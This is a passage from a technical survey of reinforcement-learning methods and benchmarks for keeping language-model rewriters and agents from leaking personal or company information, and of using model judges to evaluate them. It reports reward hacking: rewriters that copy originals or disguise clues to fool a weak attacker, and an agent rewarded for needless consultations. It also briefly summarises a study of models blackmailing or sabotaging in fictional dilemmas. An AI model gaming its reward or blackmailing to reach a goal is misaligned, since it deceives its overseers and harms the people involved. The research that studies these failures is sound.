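Without a minimum length, the rewriter learned to produce very short texts, which scored well on privacy because they gave an attacker almost nothing to use. The minimum length prevents this. Huang and colleagues had to prevent padding instead, because their reward favored including essential details, while GRASP's mainly favors leaving details out.

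Without the utility floor, the rewritten text lost more content with each round of revision. The floor slows this loss but doesn't clearly improve the tradeoff between privacy and utility. On the main test set, the version without a floor reached an inference accuracy of 0.272 and a utility of 0.815 in one round. The full version, which has the floor, took two rounds to reach nearly the same point, at 0.281 and 0.804.

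**Copying the original.** When the researchers removed the confidence term, so that privacy depended only on the number of traits guessed, the rewriter stopped hiding anything. Rewrites in a group often exposed the same number of traits, and these ties probably taught the model to copy. When eight rewrites tie on privacy, they differ only in utility, and GRPO magnifies that difference however small it is, so the rewrite closest to the original gets the highest advantage. The researchers say instead that the ties left GRPO with nothing to learn from, but that would explain only a failure to improve, and the model got much worse than it was before training. The confidence term breaks most of the ties because it rewards a rewrite for making the attacker less sure, even when the number of traits guessed stays the same.

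If the reward penalizes the rewriter only when the attacker guesses correctly, the rewriter can avoid the penalty by disguising a clue instead of removing it. Suppose a nurse writes, "Three nights on the ward and my feet are killing me," and the attacker guesses that she is a nurse. The rewriter changes "the ward" to "the floor", and the attacker now guesses that she works in a factory, so the penalty disappears. But a stronger attacker may know that American nurses call a ward "the floor" and recover her job.

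The rewriter has learned the weaknesses of one small attacker, so its rewrites may fail against others. To fix this, GRASP penalizes every confident guess, right or wrong. A guess of "factory worker" then lowers the rewriter's reward as much as "nurse" does, so the rewriter can improve its reward only by removing the clue, for instance by writing "I've been working a lot and my feet hurt."

To measure the effect of these choices, the researchers trained a separate version without each of them, except for the length limit. GLM-5, a stronger model than the one inside the reward, served as the test attacker and judged utility. The main test set has 723 comments by 25 invented people who did not appear in the training data. The hard set has 500 texts about the same people that convey traits through context instead of obvious keywords. These are the results after three rounds of rewriting:

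| Version | Main set: inference accuracy | Main set: utility | Hard set: inference accuracy | Hard set: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GRASP | 0.234 | 0.730 | 0.377 | 0.773 |
| Fine-tuning only, no GRPO | 0.388 | 0.905 | 0.564 | 0.917 |
| No confidence term | 0.643 | 0.991 | 0.773 | 0.996 |
| Only correct guesses penalized | 0.252 | 0.753 | 0.395 | 0.779 |
| No utility floor | 0.215 | 0.650 | 0.313 | 0.677 |
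| No attacker's guesses shown to the rewriter | 0.239 | 0.693 | 0.356 | 0.717 |
| Groups of four rewrites instead of eight | 0.333 | 0.870 | 0.506 | 0.888 |

The evidence for disguise is weaker than the argument for it, because the researchers compare the two versions after different numbers of rounds. On the hard set, where lower is better, they report 0.430 for the version that penalized only correct guesses and 0.377 for the full reward. Each figure comes from the round with the best balance of privacy and utility, which was the second for the former and the third for the full reward. Compared at the same round, the full reward was slightly worse after two rounds (0.436 against 0.430) and better after three (0.377 against 0.395).

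On the main set, the full reward was better in every round, but by at most 0.02. Two published evaluations of the full model on that set gave 0.319 and 0.378 after one round, which is a larger difference. Penalizing every confident guess is probably still the right choice, since it has little downside and prevents a serious failure. A more direct test would count how often the strong attacker recovers a trait that the weak one gets wrong.

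The same mismatch affects the claim that the rewriter needs to see the attacker's guesses. After equal numbers of rounds, the version that didn't see them was usually more private but less useful. The confidence term and the larger groups, however, made a clear difference to privacy on both sets.

### What GRASP achieved and what it cost

In the main comparison, the researchers also ran the original attacker-anonymizer loop with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3. They call these frontier models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were their companies' cheaper, faster options in 2025, so the results don't show how GRASP compares with the strongest current models. The table gives results on the main test set, again with GLM-5 as attacker and judge. "Best balance" is the round with the highest overall score, which is the percentage fall in inference accuracy minus the percentage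 loss of utility.

| Method | Inference accuracy | Utility | Meaning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 0.620 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Azure masking | 0.610 | 0.951 | 0.936 |
| Loop with Qwen3, best balance | 0.454 | 0.940 | 0.873 |
| Loop with Gemini 2.5 Flash, best balance | 0.367 | 0.876 | 0.750 |
| Loop with Claude Haiku 4.5, best balance | 0.365 | 0.880 | 0.755 |
| SEAL, best balance | 0.262 | 0.791 | 0.598 |
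| SEAL, most private | 0.244 | 0.698 | 0.474 |
| GRASP, one round | 0.319 | 0.895 | 0.765 |
| GRASP, best balance | 0.260 | 0.815 | 0.609 |
| GRASP, most private | 0.195 | 0.683 | 0.421 |

GRASP reduced inference accuracy from 0.620 to 0.260, while the best of the three loops reached 0.365. But GRASP also lost much of the text's meaning, and the utility score only partly reflects this loss because it averages meaning with readability and a third measure. Readability stayed above 0.98 in all these GRASP results, which helped keep utility at 0.815 even when the meaning score was only 0.609. At the most private setting, the meaning score fell to 0.421.

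The most impressive result came after one round, when GRASP leaked less and preserved slightly more of the meaning than the Claude loop did after five. For most people, stopping there would make more sense than continuing to the "best balance".

GRASP's advantage over SEAL is smaller. At their best balance of privacy and utility, the two methods were almost equally private, and GRASP's utility was 0.024 higher. GRASP could provide more privacy if the user accepted more damage to the text. Two other judge models also gave GRASP the better overall score.

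On the hard set, the Gemini and Claude loops scored slightly higher overall than GRASP, at 0.301 and 0.299 against 0.294. They leaked more but kept the text more intact. At its best balance, GRASP had an inference accuracy of 0.379 and a meaning score of 0.483, compared with 0.454 and 0.678 for the Claude loop.

One comment in the study reads "rent eats up most of my paycheck these days", and the aim is to hide that the writer has a low income. After five rounds, the Claude loop produced "housing costs take up a significant portion of my expenses these days", which still suggests that money is tight. GRASP's first version was "a lot of money is going towards housing", and by the fifth round it had become "It can be expensive to find a place to live." The researchers rightly praise GRASP's rewrites as natural and coherent, but this last version replaces the writer's complaint about their own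 rent with a general remark about the housing market.

On the main set, at GRASP's best balance, GLM-5 inferred two traits more accurately from the rewrites than from the originals. Its accuracy rose from 0.561 to 0.607 for income and from 0.321 to 0.500 for place of birth. SEAL reduced accuracy for place of birth to 0.071.

The birthplace result may be mostly noise. The published fractions suggest that only about a dozen comments in the main set have a labelled birthplace, and on the hard set GRASP reduced the attacker's score for birthplace from 0.908 to 0.126. Income is a more consistent problem, as none of the methods reduced the attacker's score much on either set. This may be partly because the labels have only five levels, from "no income" to "very high", so an attacker that always guesses "medium" will often be right. Asking the attacker to guess from a blank text would show how much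 of its score comes from luck.

GRASP runs on the user's own machine and costs about 1% as much as GPT-4o. Rewriting a comment takes 0.64 seconds on a single GPU, but a full round, in which the model also attacks its own rewrite, takes 13.8 seconds.

### When the attacker reports leaks that are not there

GRASP's remedy for disguise counts every confident guess, so the rewriter also loses reward when the attacker is confidently wrong about harmless text. It can regain that reward by deleting the text. Duan, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had already studied this problem in the untrained loop in *Look Twice before You Leap*. They use the term "ghost leak" for an inference that the attacker made up or that reveals almost nothing.

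Small attackers produce many imagined clues. In one example, a data scientist in Dublin jokes that the screens in his sitting room make it look like NASA's control centre, then discusses his chair, his desk and growing plants indoors. Llama-3-8B, acting as both attacker and anonymizer, changed the opening to "Ah, yes, the space I'm in now closely resembles a space." The loop could not distinguish real clues from imagined ones, so it kept deleting text even when little remained that needed hiding.

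Duan and colleagues add a third role, the arbitrator, and call the system RLAA. For each alleged leak, the arbitrator reads the text and the attacker's reasoning and rates the inference as high, medium, low or invalid. In the main experiment, only leaks rated high or medium go to the anonymizer. If there are none, the process stops. One small model plays all three roles without any extra training. The researchers assume that a model can check a specific claim more reliably than it can produce one.

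They tested RLAA with Llama-3-8B on 525 synthetic conversations, using the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the test attacker. The attacker inferred 44.4% of the traits from the original texts, 19.5% after the ordinary loop and 21.3% after RLAA. Adding the arbitrator therefore reduced privacy slightly, but it raised utility from 0.730 to 0.879. On a second dataset, of posts in which people disclose health conditions, RLAA did better than the ordinary loop on both privacy and utility.

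The researchers also asked three people to check a sample of 200 cases by hand. The published percentages imply that only 44 of the alleged leaks were real. The arbitrator let through 42 of those 44, along with 30 of the 156 false ones. So nearly four in five of the attacker's reports were false, and a loop that acts on all of them will do most of its editing for nothing. (The sample covers whole runs, including late rounds when most real leaks have presumably gone.)

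Stricter editing didn't help either. When the anonymizer also acted on leaks rated low, utility dropped to 0.837 and the attacker did slightly better, at 22.4%.

The extra checking roughly doubles the processing time per conversation, from 95 to 197 seconds on a high-end graphics card. That is acceptable for preparing a dataset but far too slow for a live chatbot.

A small model can learn to over-edit from its teacher. When Duan and colleagues trained SEAL by its published recipe and ran it on the same conversations, the attacker's success rate fell to 17.9%, but utility also fell, to 0.464. They argue that SEAL learned how its teacher edits but not when to stop. A student can learn some restraint from a teacher that shows it. In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to imitate a teacher that had to answer "unknown" when it could not reasonably infer a trait. The student kept utility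 at 0.967, although the attacker still inferred 29.4% of the traits.

An arbitrator might also improve GRASP's reward by limiting the penalty to guesses that the text supports. The disguised "factory worker" guess would still be penalized, because "on the floor" suggests a factory. Unsupported guesses would not be penalized, so the rewriter would have no reason to delete harmless sentences. Neither study tried this combination, which would slow training because the arbitrator would have to check the guesses for all eight rewrites.

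### Hiding writing style

Even if a text reveals no traits, someone with other samples of the author's writing may recognize its style. *Keep It Private* (2024) was an early attempt to hide style with reinforcement learning while preserving meaning. *TAROT* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2024) rewarded a small model for preserving meaning and moving away from the author's style. On film reviews by 20 authors, a classifier's success at naming the author fell from 99.8% to 17.3%, but a second classifier's success at judging whether a review was positive also fell, from 79.5% to 60.7%. *STAMP* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues) gives the highest reward when the attacker assigns equal probability to every candidate author, so a wrong answer given high probability receives little reward. It also puts more weight on privacy for people with unusual styles, who are easier to recognize. On film reviews,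 STAMP hid authors about as well as TAROT did (attacker scores of 0.352 and 0.347) but kept far more of the sentiment (0.819 and 0.571).

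## Training agents that disclose over many steps

The rewards described so far score one message at a time, but an agent may send dozens, and whoever receives them can keep them all. Suppose an agent works for one person in a population of ten million and sends three queries, each of which fits one person in 100. Any single query leaves 100,000 candidates. If the three details are independent of each other, the queries together leave

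10,000,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 10 candidates

A rule that let through any message with at least 1,000 matching people would pass all three queries.

The reward has to cover the agent's messages together, because how much a query gives away depends on what the agent has already sent. If the agent mentions the same detail three times, the reader still has 100,000 candidates, but adding up a separate score for each message would count the disclosure three times. Real details also overlap. Many nurses work nights, so once a reader knows that someone is a nurse, learning that she works nights rules out a smaller share of the candidates than it would in the general population.

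A low leak rate per message can add up to a high one for a regular user. Schneier (2026), in *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*, quotes research in which GPT-5's rate of inappropriate disclosures rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. Running the same prompt five times raised the rate to 25.1%, because the model leaked different details on different runs.

### How searches reveal a private document

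MosaicLeaks, a test of research agents by Gurung and colleagues, shows that queries can together reveal a private fact even when the leak doesn't involve counting people. In one example, an agent is asked how much online traffic grew in 2020 at Lee's Market, a fictional retailer. The answer, 15%, is in a private file, but the agent also searches the web for it twice. Its next question depends on that answer, so it then searches for something else involving 15%. No single query contains enough to show that 15% is the growth figure, but someone who reads them in order can infer it.

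The benchmark has 1,001 chains of questions, averaging 3.4 questions each. Later questions in a chain depend on the answers to earlier ones, and 790 of the chains mix private documents with web pages. The private documents are synthetic and belong to three invented companies. When the researchers built the chains, they had a model write trial searches for each link between documents and kept the link only if at least one search contained the connecting detail. Because this selects tasks that are likely to cause leaks, agents would probably leak less in ordinary research than the benchmark's leak rates suggest.

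An attacker model, StepFun-3.5-Flash, reads an agent's web queries and tries to do three things:

- guess which questions the agent is researching (intent leakage)
- answer questions about the private documents (answer leakage)
- state true facts about those documents without seeing any questions (full-information leakage)

The main metric, privacy leakage, is the percentage of chains in which the attacker gets at least one private answer or fact fully or partly right. It doesn't count intent leakage, so an agent can score well while revealing what its company is looking into.

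Before extra training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct leaked on 34.0% of chains and answered every question correctly on 48.7%. Telling it to avoid leaks cut leakage to 25.5%, mainly because it searched less, and the share of chains it solved fell to 44.5%.

### Rewarding the steps and the leaks together

A chain often takes more than 30 calls to the model, and a single reward at the end would apply equally to all of them. Gurung and colleagues instead reward individual steps, and compare each step only with other attempts at the same stage of the same question.

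When the agent plans its searches, it gets a reward of 1.25 for retrieving the document with the answer, 0.25 for searching the right source without finding it, and nothing for searching the wrong source. If it already has the document, it gets 1 for not searching again. It gets a penalty of 1 for output that the software can't read. When the agent then chooses which documents to open, it gets 1 for picking the right one.

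The privacy penalty applies to each batch of web queries. A small classifier estimates the probability P that a set of queries leaks something, and the software calculates two costs:

direct cost = max(0, P(this batch) − 0.5)

mosaic cost = max(0, P(all recent batches) − max(P(recent batches without this one), 0.5))

The penalty is the larger of the direct cost and the mosaic cost. Suppose the classifier gives a probability of 0.2 for a new batch alone, 0.4 for the earlier batches, and 0.9 for all of them together. The direct cost is zero and the mosaic cost is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the penalty is 0.4. If the batch also finds the right document, its total reward is 1.25 − 0.4 = 0.85.

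The penalty is at most 0.5. A batch that finds the document but leaks badly therefore earns at least 0.75, while a harmless batch that misses it earns at most 0.25. Training pushes the agent towards successful searches that leak less, but never towards giving up a document to protect a secret. This suits a company that cares most about getting answers, but a hospital might want a larger penalty.

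"Recent" here means only the current question and the one before it, so the agent receives no mosaic penalty when its queries leak something only in combination with queries from much earlier in the chain.

The researchers trained the classifier on 26,734 lists of queries that StepFun-3.5-Flash had labelled. On new lists, it caught 76.3% of the leaks, and 62.5% of its warnings were correct. Without this training, the same model flagged every list as a leak, so the agent could not have learned from it which queries to avoid.

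These are the results on 344 test chains, in percent except for the last column:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Chains solved | Privacy leakage | Intent leakage | Web queries per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 48.7 | 34.0 | 51.1 | 3.8 |
| Privacy instruction only | 44.5 | 25.5 | 39.1 | 3.2 |
| Trained on task rewards | 59.3 | 51.8 | 63.5 | 7.4 |
| Trained on task and privacy rewards | 58.1 | 6.5 | 24.2 | 5.1 |

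Training for the task alone made leakage much worse, partly because the agent learned to search more. Adding the privacy penalty removed most of the leakage and lowered the share of chains solved by about one point. The agent still searched more than the original model did, but it worded its queries differently. The share of queries that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8%, and the share that contained a percentage fell from 17.3% to 5.3%. For example, the original model searched for security firms reporting that "20% of newly observed domains" were malicious, while the trained model left out the figure.

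With the direct cost alone, leakage was 15.1%. Most of the improvement over task-only training therefore came from scoring batches separately, and adding the mosaic cost removed more than half of the remaining leakage. However, a batch can contain several queries, so even the direct cost catches some combinations. Each version was trained only once, so small differences between them are unreliable.

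Two comparisons make the result less striking. Gemma 4 31B, a much larger open model with none of this training, leaked on only 1.9% of chains when told to protect privacy, and it solved 60.8% of them. The other comparison is a simple filter that deleted the company's name, and any other names it had recognized in the private files, from outgoing queries. It cut the original Qwen model's leakage from 34.0% to 11.6% without reducing the number of chains solved. The trained agent is still the better choice for a company that can only run a small model, and adding the filter cut its leakage to 2.0%.

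Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger attacker, found more leakage when it replaced StepFun-3.5-Flash on 100 of the chains. It found privacy leakage on 14.3% of the trained agent's chains and 52.0% of the original model's. It also identified what the trained agent was researching on 75.7% of its chains. The agent has learned to hide figures and names much better than it hides the subject of its research.

### A reward for a whole medical consultation

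*MosaicLeaks* penalizes each batch as the agent sends it. *PrivMeSA* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead scores everything the agent sent outside the hospital after the consultation ends. The agent is a small local model that plays an emergency department doctor. It can consult three remote specialists: one interprets test results, one suggests diagnoses, and one advises on whether to admit the patient. The specialists can't see the patient's record, but they may ask for more information, including the patient's job or household.

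The cases replay real emergency visits from a de-identified American dataset, MIMIC-IV-ED. The researchers added invented personal details to each record, such as an employer, a home address and a next of kin, so that they could count how often the agent passed them on. The reward for a visit is

reward = share of tasks correct + 0.5 × discretion + 0.4 × anonymity

The tasks are to predict the diagnosis, whether the patient goes home, and, for admitted patients, whether the hospital will record a procedure. Discretion is the share of the invented details that the agent did not send.

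Anonymity depends on a search of the dataset's full registry of 205,504 patients. An attacker model reads the outgoing messages and extracts facts such as age, sex, vital signs and the main complaint. Software then counts the patients who match, which gives k. Unlike an estimate of k built from population percentages, this is a count of actual records. The score is

log k ÷ log 205,504

It equals 1 if everyone matches and 0 if only one person does. The logarithm makes each tenfold narrowing cost the same, whether from 10,000 patients to 1,000 or from 100 to 10. (The full formula repeats the count while adding one group of facts at a time, then averages the scores.)

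### What the specialists could work out together

The specialists might share what they learn, so Wang and colleagues calculate one anonymity score from all the messages pooled together and another from the view of whichever specialist learned the most. The anonymity term is the average of the two scores.

Suppose the messages to the first specialist match 2,000 patients, those to the second match 1,000, and both sets together match ten. Ignoring the averaging over groups of facts, the pooled score is 0.19 and the score for the better-informed specialist is 0.56, so anonymity is 0.38. If the agent sent everything to one specialist, anonymity would be 0.19. The reward therefore encourages the agent to spread details among recipients.

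Half of the anonymity term rewards the agent for spreading details across recipients, which makes sense if the recipients are separate organizations that keep their records apart. In this experiment, all three specialists are copies of GPT-5.6-Luna, and the researchers assume that they pool what they receive, so spreading the details protects nobody. Scoring only the pooled view would match the stated threat better.

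The reward also treats silence oddly. If the agent sends nothing, all 205,504 patients still match, but the reward fixes discretion at 0.9 and anonymity at 0.65, the anonymity score for matching about 2,800 patients. These fixed scores were meant to make the agent's decision to consult depend on accuracy. But a consultation that reveals no personal details and matches 7,916 patients, the median after training, scores at least 0.08 more than silence. The agent therefore has a small incentive to consult even when doing so has no medical benefit.

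The researchers tested the system on 100 patients who were not in its training data, each with three to ten visits. In the table, "identifiable" means that ten or fewer patients in the registry match. All figures are percentages.

| Local model and method | Mean accuracy | Visits leaking a personal detail | Identifiable from one visit | Identifiable from all visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, privacy instructions only | 56.4 | 94.3 | 48 | 92 |
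| Gemma 4 12B, PAPILLON | 52.6 | 21.2 | 1 | 8 |
| Gemma 4 12B, PrivMeSA | 59.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Granite 4.2 8B, privacy instructions only | 42.5 | 98.0 | 74 | 99 |
| Granite 4.2 8B, PAPILLON | 42.0 | 79.9 | 42 | 91 |
| Granite 4.2 8B, PrivMeSA | 58.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

PAPILLON rewrites each message separately. With Gemma, 1% of visits were identifiable on their own, but 8% of patients were identifiable when their visits were combined. With Granite, the figures were 42% and 91%. With PrivMeSA, all of a patient's visits combined still matched a median of more than 3,500 patients.

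Part of the accuracy gain doesn't depend on consulting specialists. Gemma reached 56.2% when the researchers trained it to work alone, so the specialists added three points, mostly on diagnosis. A hospital might reasonably decide that a three-point gain doesn't justify sending them any information.

The zeros also depend on which facts the attacker looks for. It extracts demographics, how the patient arrived, the number of earlier visits, vital signs and the main complaint, but not medications or laboratory results, which one of the specialists exists to interpret. A reader with access to the hospital's laboratory records might narrow down the possible patients much further.

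PrivMeSA also reduces the number of messages the agent sends. After each consultation, a local model turns the specialist's advice into a general lesson, and the agent checks these lessons before asking again. Over 897 visits, starting with an empty memory, this cut messages from 7.02 to 5.98 per visit without lowering accuracy.

### Why rewarding the final goal can fail

In a shorter experiment with one remote consultant, Wang and colleagues found that scoring each visit separately protected patients better than calculating anonymity from their first three visits combined. The combined reward left 96% of patients identifiable, compared with 61% for the separate one, even though it seems closer to the aim of protecting patients across all their visits.

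The cause was tied scores, which give GRPO no training signal. Before training, the agent revealed so much that three visits together usually pointed to a single patient. Revealing less on one visit didn't raise the score, because the other two still identified the patient. The score for a single visit started higher and improved with each detail the agent left out.

Scoring visits individually can substitute for scoring them together because a patient who matches all the visits must also match each one, so vaguer visits tend to leave more people in the combined set. This is not guaranteed, as the 61% shows. A developer could start by scoring single visits and switch to scoring them together once the agent is careful enough for the combined score to vary.

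### Learning what suits the recipient

Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) had earlier trained models on a wider range of situations but scored only one action at a time. Their paper, *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, built on Nissenbaum's account of privacy. Lan, the lead researcher, describes the project most fully in a dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026).

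The team had GPT-4 write 729 examples, of which 590 served for training. Each gives the model a task, such as sending an email to book an appointment, along with a mixture of details that it should and should not share. The examples cover ten areas of life, including healthcare, finance and friendships. The model first reasons about whether each detail belongs in the message, then writes it. The reward is

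reward = share of required keywords included − share of restricted keywords included

or −1 if the model doesn't follow the format. Only the final message counts, so the model may mention a secret while reasoning.

On 73 held-out examples, training raised the share of messages with no restricted details from 46.9% to 75.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 38.8% to 89.1% for Mistral-7B. The researchers then used PrivacyLens, a benchmark with human-annotated norms. In each test, a model reads a long record of tool use and takes a final action, such as sending an email. The table gives the results from Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI*. Leakage is the percentage of actions that reveal a sensitive detail, and a judge model scores helpfulness from 0 to 3.

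| Model | Leakage: original | Leakage: reasoning prompt | Leakage: trained | Helpfulness: original | Helpfulness: reasoning prompt | Helpfulness: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 47.9 | 28.8 | 31.1 | 1.78 | 1.17 | 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.3 | 44.8 | 33.7 | 1.99 | 2.13 | 2.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.2 | 21.3 | 18.5 | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.9 | 42.8 | 33.9 | 2.37 | 2.27 | 2.30 |

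Training reduced leakage by about a third for three of the four models, with little change in helpfulness. For Mistral, the reasoning prompt seems to have reduced leakage slightly more than training did, but by making the model less helpful. Lan reports that among Mistral replies the judge rated at least 2 for helpfulness, leakage was 46.6% with the prompt and 29.6% after training. On the same measure, Llama's leakage fell from 38.9% to 29.4%. The overall figures obscure this improvement because so many of Llama's replies were unhelpful.

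The trained models still leaked in about a third of the useful cases, and PrivacyLens is an easier test than real work. Microsoft converted the benchmark into live tasks in which agents use email and other tools. OpenAI's o3, with only a general privacy instruction, leaked on 17.4% of the original two-tool tasks and 24.3% of the live ones.

### Whether the training carries over

A model that has learned to leave out one company's name may not have learned to judge what to withhold in other cases. The studies test this in different ways, with mixed results.

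**New companies and tasks.** The 344 test chains in *MosaicLeaks* concern a company that did not appear in training, so the agent has not merely memorized names to avoid. But the questions come from the same process as those in training, and the agent follows the same steps. Lan and colleagues also tested their models on PrivacyLens, which was a bigger change from training, and the gains were smaller. Training cut Mistral's rate of messages with restricted details by 82% on the synthetic examples, but cut leakage by 35% on PrivacyLens. The two measures differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the improvement was specific to the training examples.

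Wang and colleagues trained one version of their agent with specialists that never asked for personal information. When it met specialists who did ask, it disclosed a personal detail on 80.8% of visits, compared with 0.9% for a version that had practised refusing. The two versions were almost equally accurate. Learning what to volunteer evidently did not teach the agent what to withhold when asked.

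*Loyal Agents* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models to negotiate for a client without revealing private facts such as the client's budget. An opponent model reads each reply and guesses the private facts, and the reward is usefulness minus half the leakage. Training cut the leakage score of Qwen3-4B from 57.7% to 19.0%. Against an opponent it had not trained with, the model kept 86.5% of that reduction, and a trained Llama model kept 82.5% of its own reduction. These scores cover single replies, so they don't show whether an opponent could extract the budget over a long negotiation.

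On PrincipalBench, an outside test of loyalty to a client, the trained Qwen model's rate of harmful failures fell from 41.7% to 12.0%. The training changed how the model behaved in new situations, but the benefit for privacy was small, with the leak rate falling only from 12.0% to 10.2%. Training on mathematics or stories instead did not consistently improve loyalty.

Transfer to new kinds of detail has been tested least. PrivMeSA's test patients had the same types of invented details as its training patients, and *MosaicLeaks* covers only company facts. *Context Reasoner* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model to judge privacy and AI-law cases also improved its results on other legal tests. But those tests require only a verdict, and a model that can say a disclosure would be wrong may still make it when writing an email. Lan notes that PrivacyLens found a sharp gap between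 how models judge disclosures and how they act.

Anthropic's work on a different problem is a reason for caution about all of these results. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone or sabotage a rival to reach its goal. Training on very similar dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on the test dilemmas but not in separate automated audits. If the same happens with privacy, an agent could do well on new *MosaicLeaks* chains and still be careless elsewhere.

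They also found that training carried over better when it used conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives carefully reasoned advice. Using about one twenty-eighth as much data, this matched the best result from training on similar dilemmas, and the model did better on the audits. The privacy equivalent would be to train a model to advise people on what to tell an employer, a doctor or a stranger, and why. It is only a hypothesis that this would work too, because blackmail and oversharing are different failures and the experiments used much larger models than the ones here.

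A demanding test would change the task, the recipient and the type of detail at once. For example, researchers could give the agent trained on *MosaicLeaks* the nurse's private files and have it search the web for her. The agent has learned to leave out company names and percentages, which might keep Larkfield Hospital out of its queries, but its training included nothing about pregnancy.

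## Checking rewrites with automated judges

A developer who has trained a rewriter needs to know how often it leaks identifying details and how often it removes details the task needs. Word matching misses paraphrases and indirect clues, and paying people to review every rewrite costs too much. For *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?*, Meisenbacher, Klymenko and Matthes (2025) paid £2,031 for 13,540 human ratings of how private a text was, and less than an estimated $20 for 16,250 ratings by language models. Most researchers therefore use a language model as the judge. Judges also make mistakes, so a leak rate from a judge means little until someone has measured how often the judge is wrong.

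### Setting up the judge

The judge needs both the original and the rewrite as input. The rewrite alone doesn't show whether the rewriter dropped an allergy or added one that wasn't in the original. Huang and colleagues give their judge, GPT-4o-mini, the user's request, the rewrite, and the lists of essential and non-essential spans. They leave out the name of the system that wrote the rewrite so that it can't bias the judgement.

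Leakage and lost content need separate questions, because a single verdict on whether a rewrite is "good" hides which of the two went wrong. Huang and colleagues' instructions divide leaks into four kinds, illustrated here with the nurse's request:

- a direct leak keeps a detail almost word for word ("Larkfield Hospital")
- a semantic leak paraphrases it ("an RN" for "a nurse")
- an inferential leak lets a reader work it out ("on my ward")
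- a combination leak joins harmless clues that together fit very few people

To find lost content, the judge checks whether an essential fact is missing or too vague, whether the request has become too general or turned into a different task, and whether the rewrite adds any assumptions. Before reporting a loss, it must check whether the remote model could still help without the missing detail. It lists invented sensitive details separately. It quotes the phrase responsible for each problem, if there is one, so a person can check the flag quickly.

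Li and colleagues ask their judge a narrower question about each private detail on a list, which is whether the rewritten prompt contains it. The leakage score is the share of listed details that the judge finds. The judge's answers are easier to check against human answers, but the judge can't find a leak that nobody listed. A developer can use both kinds of question.

When a judge compares two replies, the order in which it reads them can affect its choice. Li and colleagues run each comparison twice, with the order swapped, and record a tie if the preferred reply changes. Ties count as successes for the rewriter, so an unreliable judge inflates the score. A judge that always preferred whichever reply came first would produce only ties and a score of 100%. Publishing the share of ties would reveal this problem.

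The developer should then test the judge on rewrites with known faults. The developer can take rewrites that people have confirmed are clean, make one change to each, and count how many changes the judge reports. For the nurse, the clean rewrite is "Which antibiotics are safe for a pregnant adult with a penicillin allergy who has a sinus infection?"

| Change to the clean rewrite | What the judge should report |
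|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| Add "I work at Larkfield Hospital" | Direct leak |
| Add "I look after patients on a ward" | Inferential leak of her job |
| Delete "pregnant" | Missing essential fact |
| Change "a penicillin allergy" to "a drug allergy" | Essential fact too vague |
| Add "that began after a flight" | Unsupported addition |

The unchanged rewrites matter as much as the others, because they show how often the judge raises false alarms.

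Loiseau and colleagues ran a simpler version of this test by scoring the original texts, which should get privacy scores close to 0. The originals scored 0 out of 100 on three of the five datasets and 5.6 on requests from Li and colleagues' collection. The 5.6 probably means that the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, missed about one listed detail in 18, even though nothing had been hidden. Original texts are full of obvious details, so this test can't show whether a judge would notice one subtle clue in an otherwise clean rewrite.

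### How far judges agree with people

Meisenbacher and colleagues compared language models' privacy ratings with people's. They chose 250 texts, 25 from each of ten collections, including blog posts, Enron emails, medical questions, Reddit confessions and reviews. For seven of the collections, they trained a classifier to guess the author or the author's gender, then picked texts ranging from its least to its most confident guesses. Thirteen models and 677 people from 45 countries rated the texts from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely private). Each person rated 20 texts, and each text received about 55 human ratings.

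The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was only 0.39 among people, compared with 0.54 among models given a simple prompt and 0.58 among models given a prompt that defined each point on the scale. Pairs of people averaged 0.54, but that figure is unreliable because each participant rated only 20 of the 250 texts, so two participants would have had only one or two texts in common on average.

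The models agreed strongly with the average human rating but much less with individual raters. This is expected, because averaging 55 ratings cancels out most personal differences. A judge can therefore predict the typical view quite well and still be wrong about what a particular user would mind revealing.

Agreement between judges varied greatly with model size. It was 0.84 among the seven proprietary models and 0.83 between the two largest open ones, but 0.13 between the two smallest, which have about a billion parameters each. A model small enough to run on any machine may be a poor judge.

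Meisenbacher and colleagues conclude that models tend to overestimate how private a text is, because the models' average rating was 2.6 and the human average was 2.4. Small models account for most of that difference. Llama-3.2-1B averaged 3.6, while the seven proprietary models averaged 2.3, slightly below the human figure. So developers can't assume that a strong judge will err on the side of caution.

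The study also illustrates a problem with using a single privacy score. Its scale combined identifiability with sensitivity, so two participants followed the instructions but rated texts by different criteria. One rated any text harmless if it didn't identify the writer, whatever else it revealed. The other gave higher ratings to texts on sensitive topics such as mental health. The raters also saw single texts, not an original beside its rewrite, so the results are only weak evidence of how well a judge detects private information left in a rewrite.

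The comparator that Zhou and colleagues used to guide their search does a task closer to that one, since it compares two versions of the same message. At least five people labeled each of 150 pairs. The comparator matched the human label on 71% of all pairs and on 89% of those where at least 80% of the raters agreed. Agreement was below 80% on over half of the pairs, and these figures imply that the comparator matched the human label on only a little over half of those.

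Using a stronger model as the judge didn't help much. OpenAI's o1 and o3 each matched people's judgments on 70% of pairs. On pairs where people largely agreed with each other, o1 matched them 90% of the time and o3 89%. The best models' errors were often on pairs that people had called equal, where the models picked one version because of a difference that people didn't notice or care about. The models also gave too much weight to how specific a detail was, for example treating a date as more revealing than a name. On disputed pairs, the human label reflects only a narrow preference, so a developer should report results for clear and disputed cases separately.

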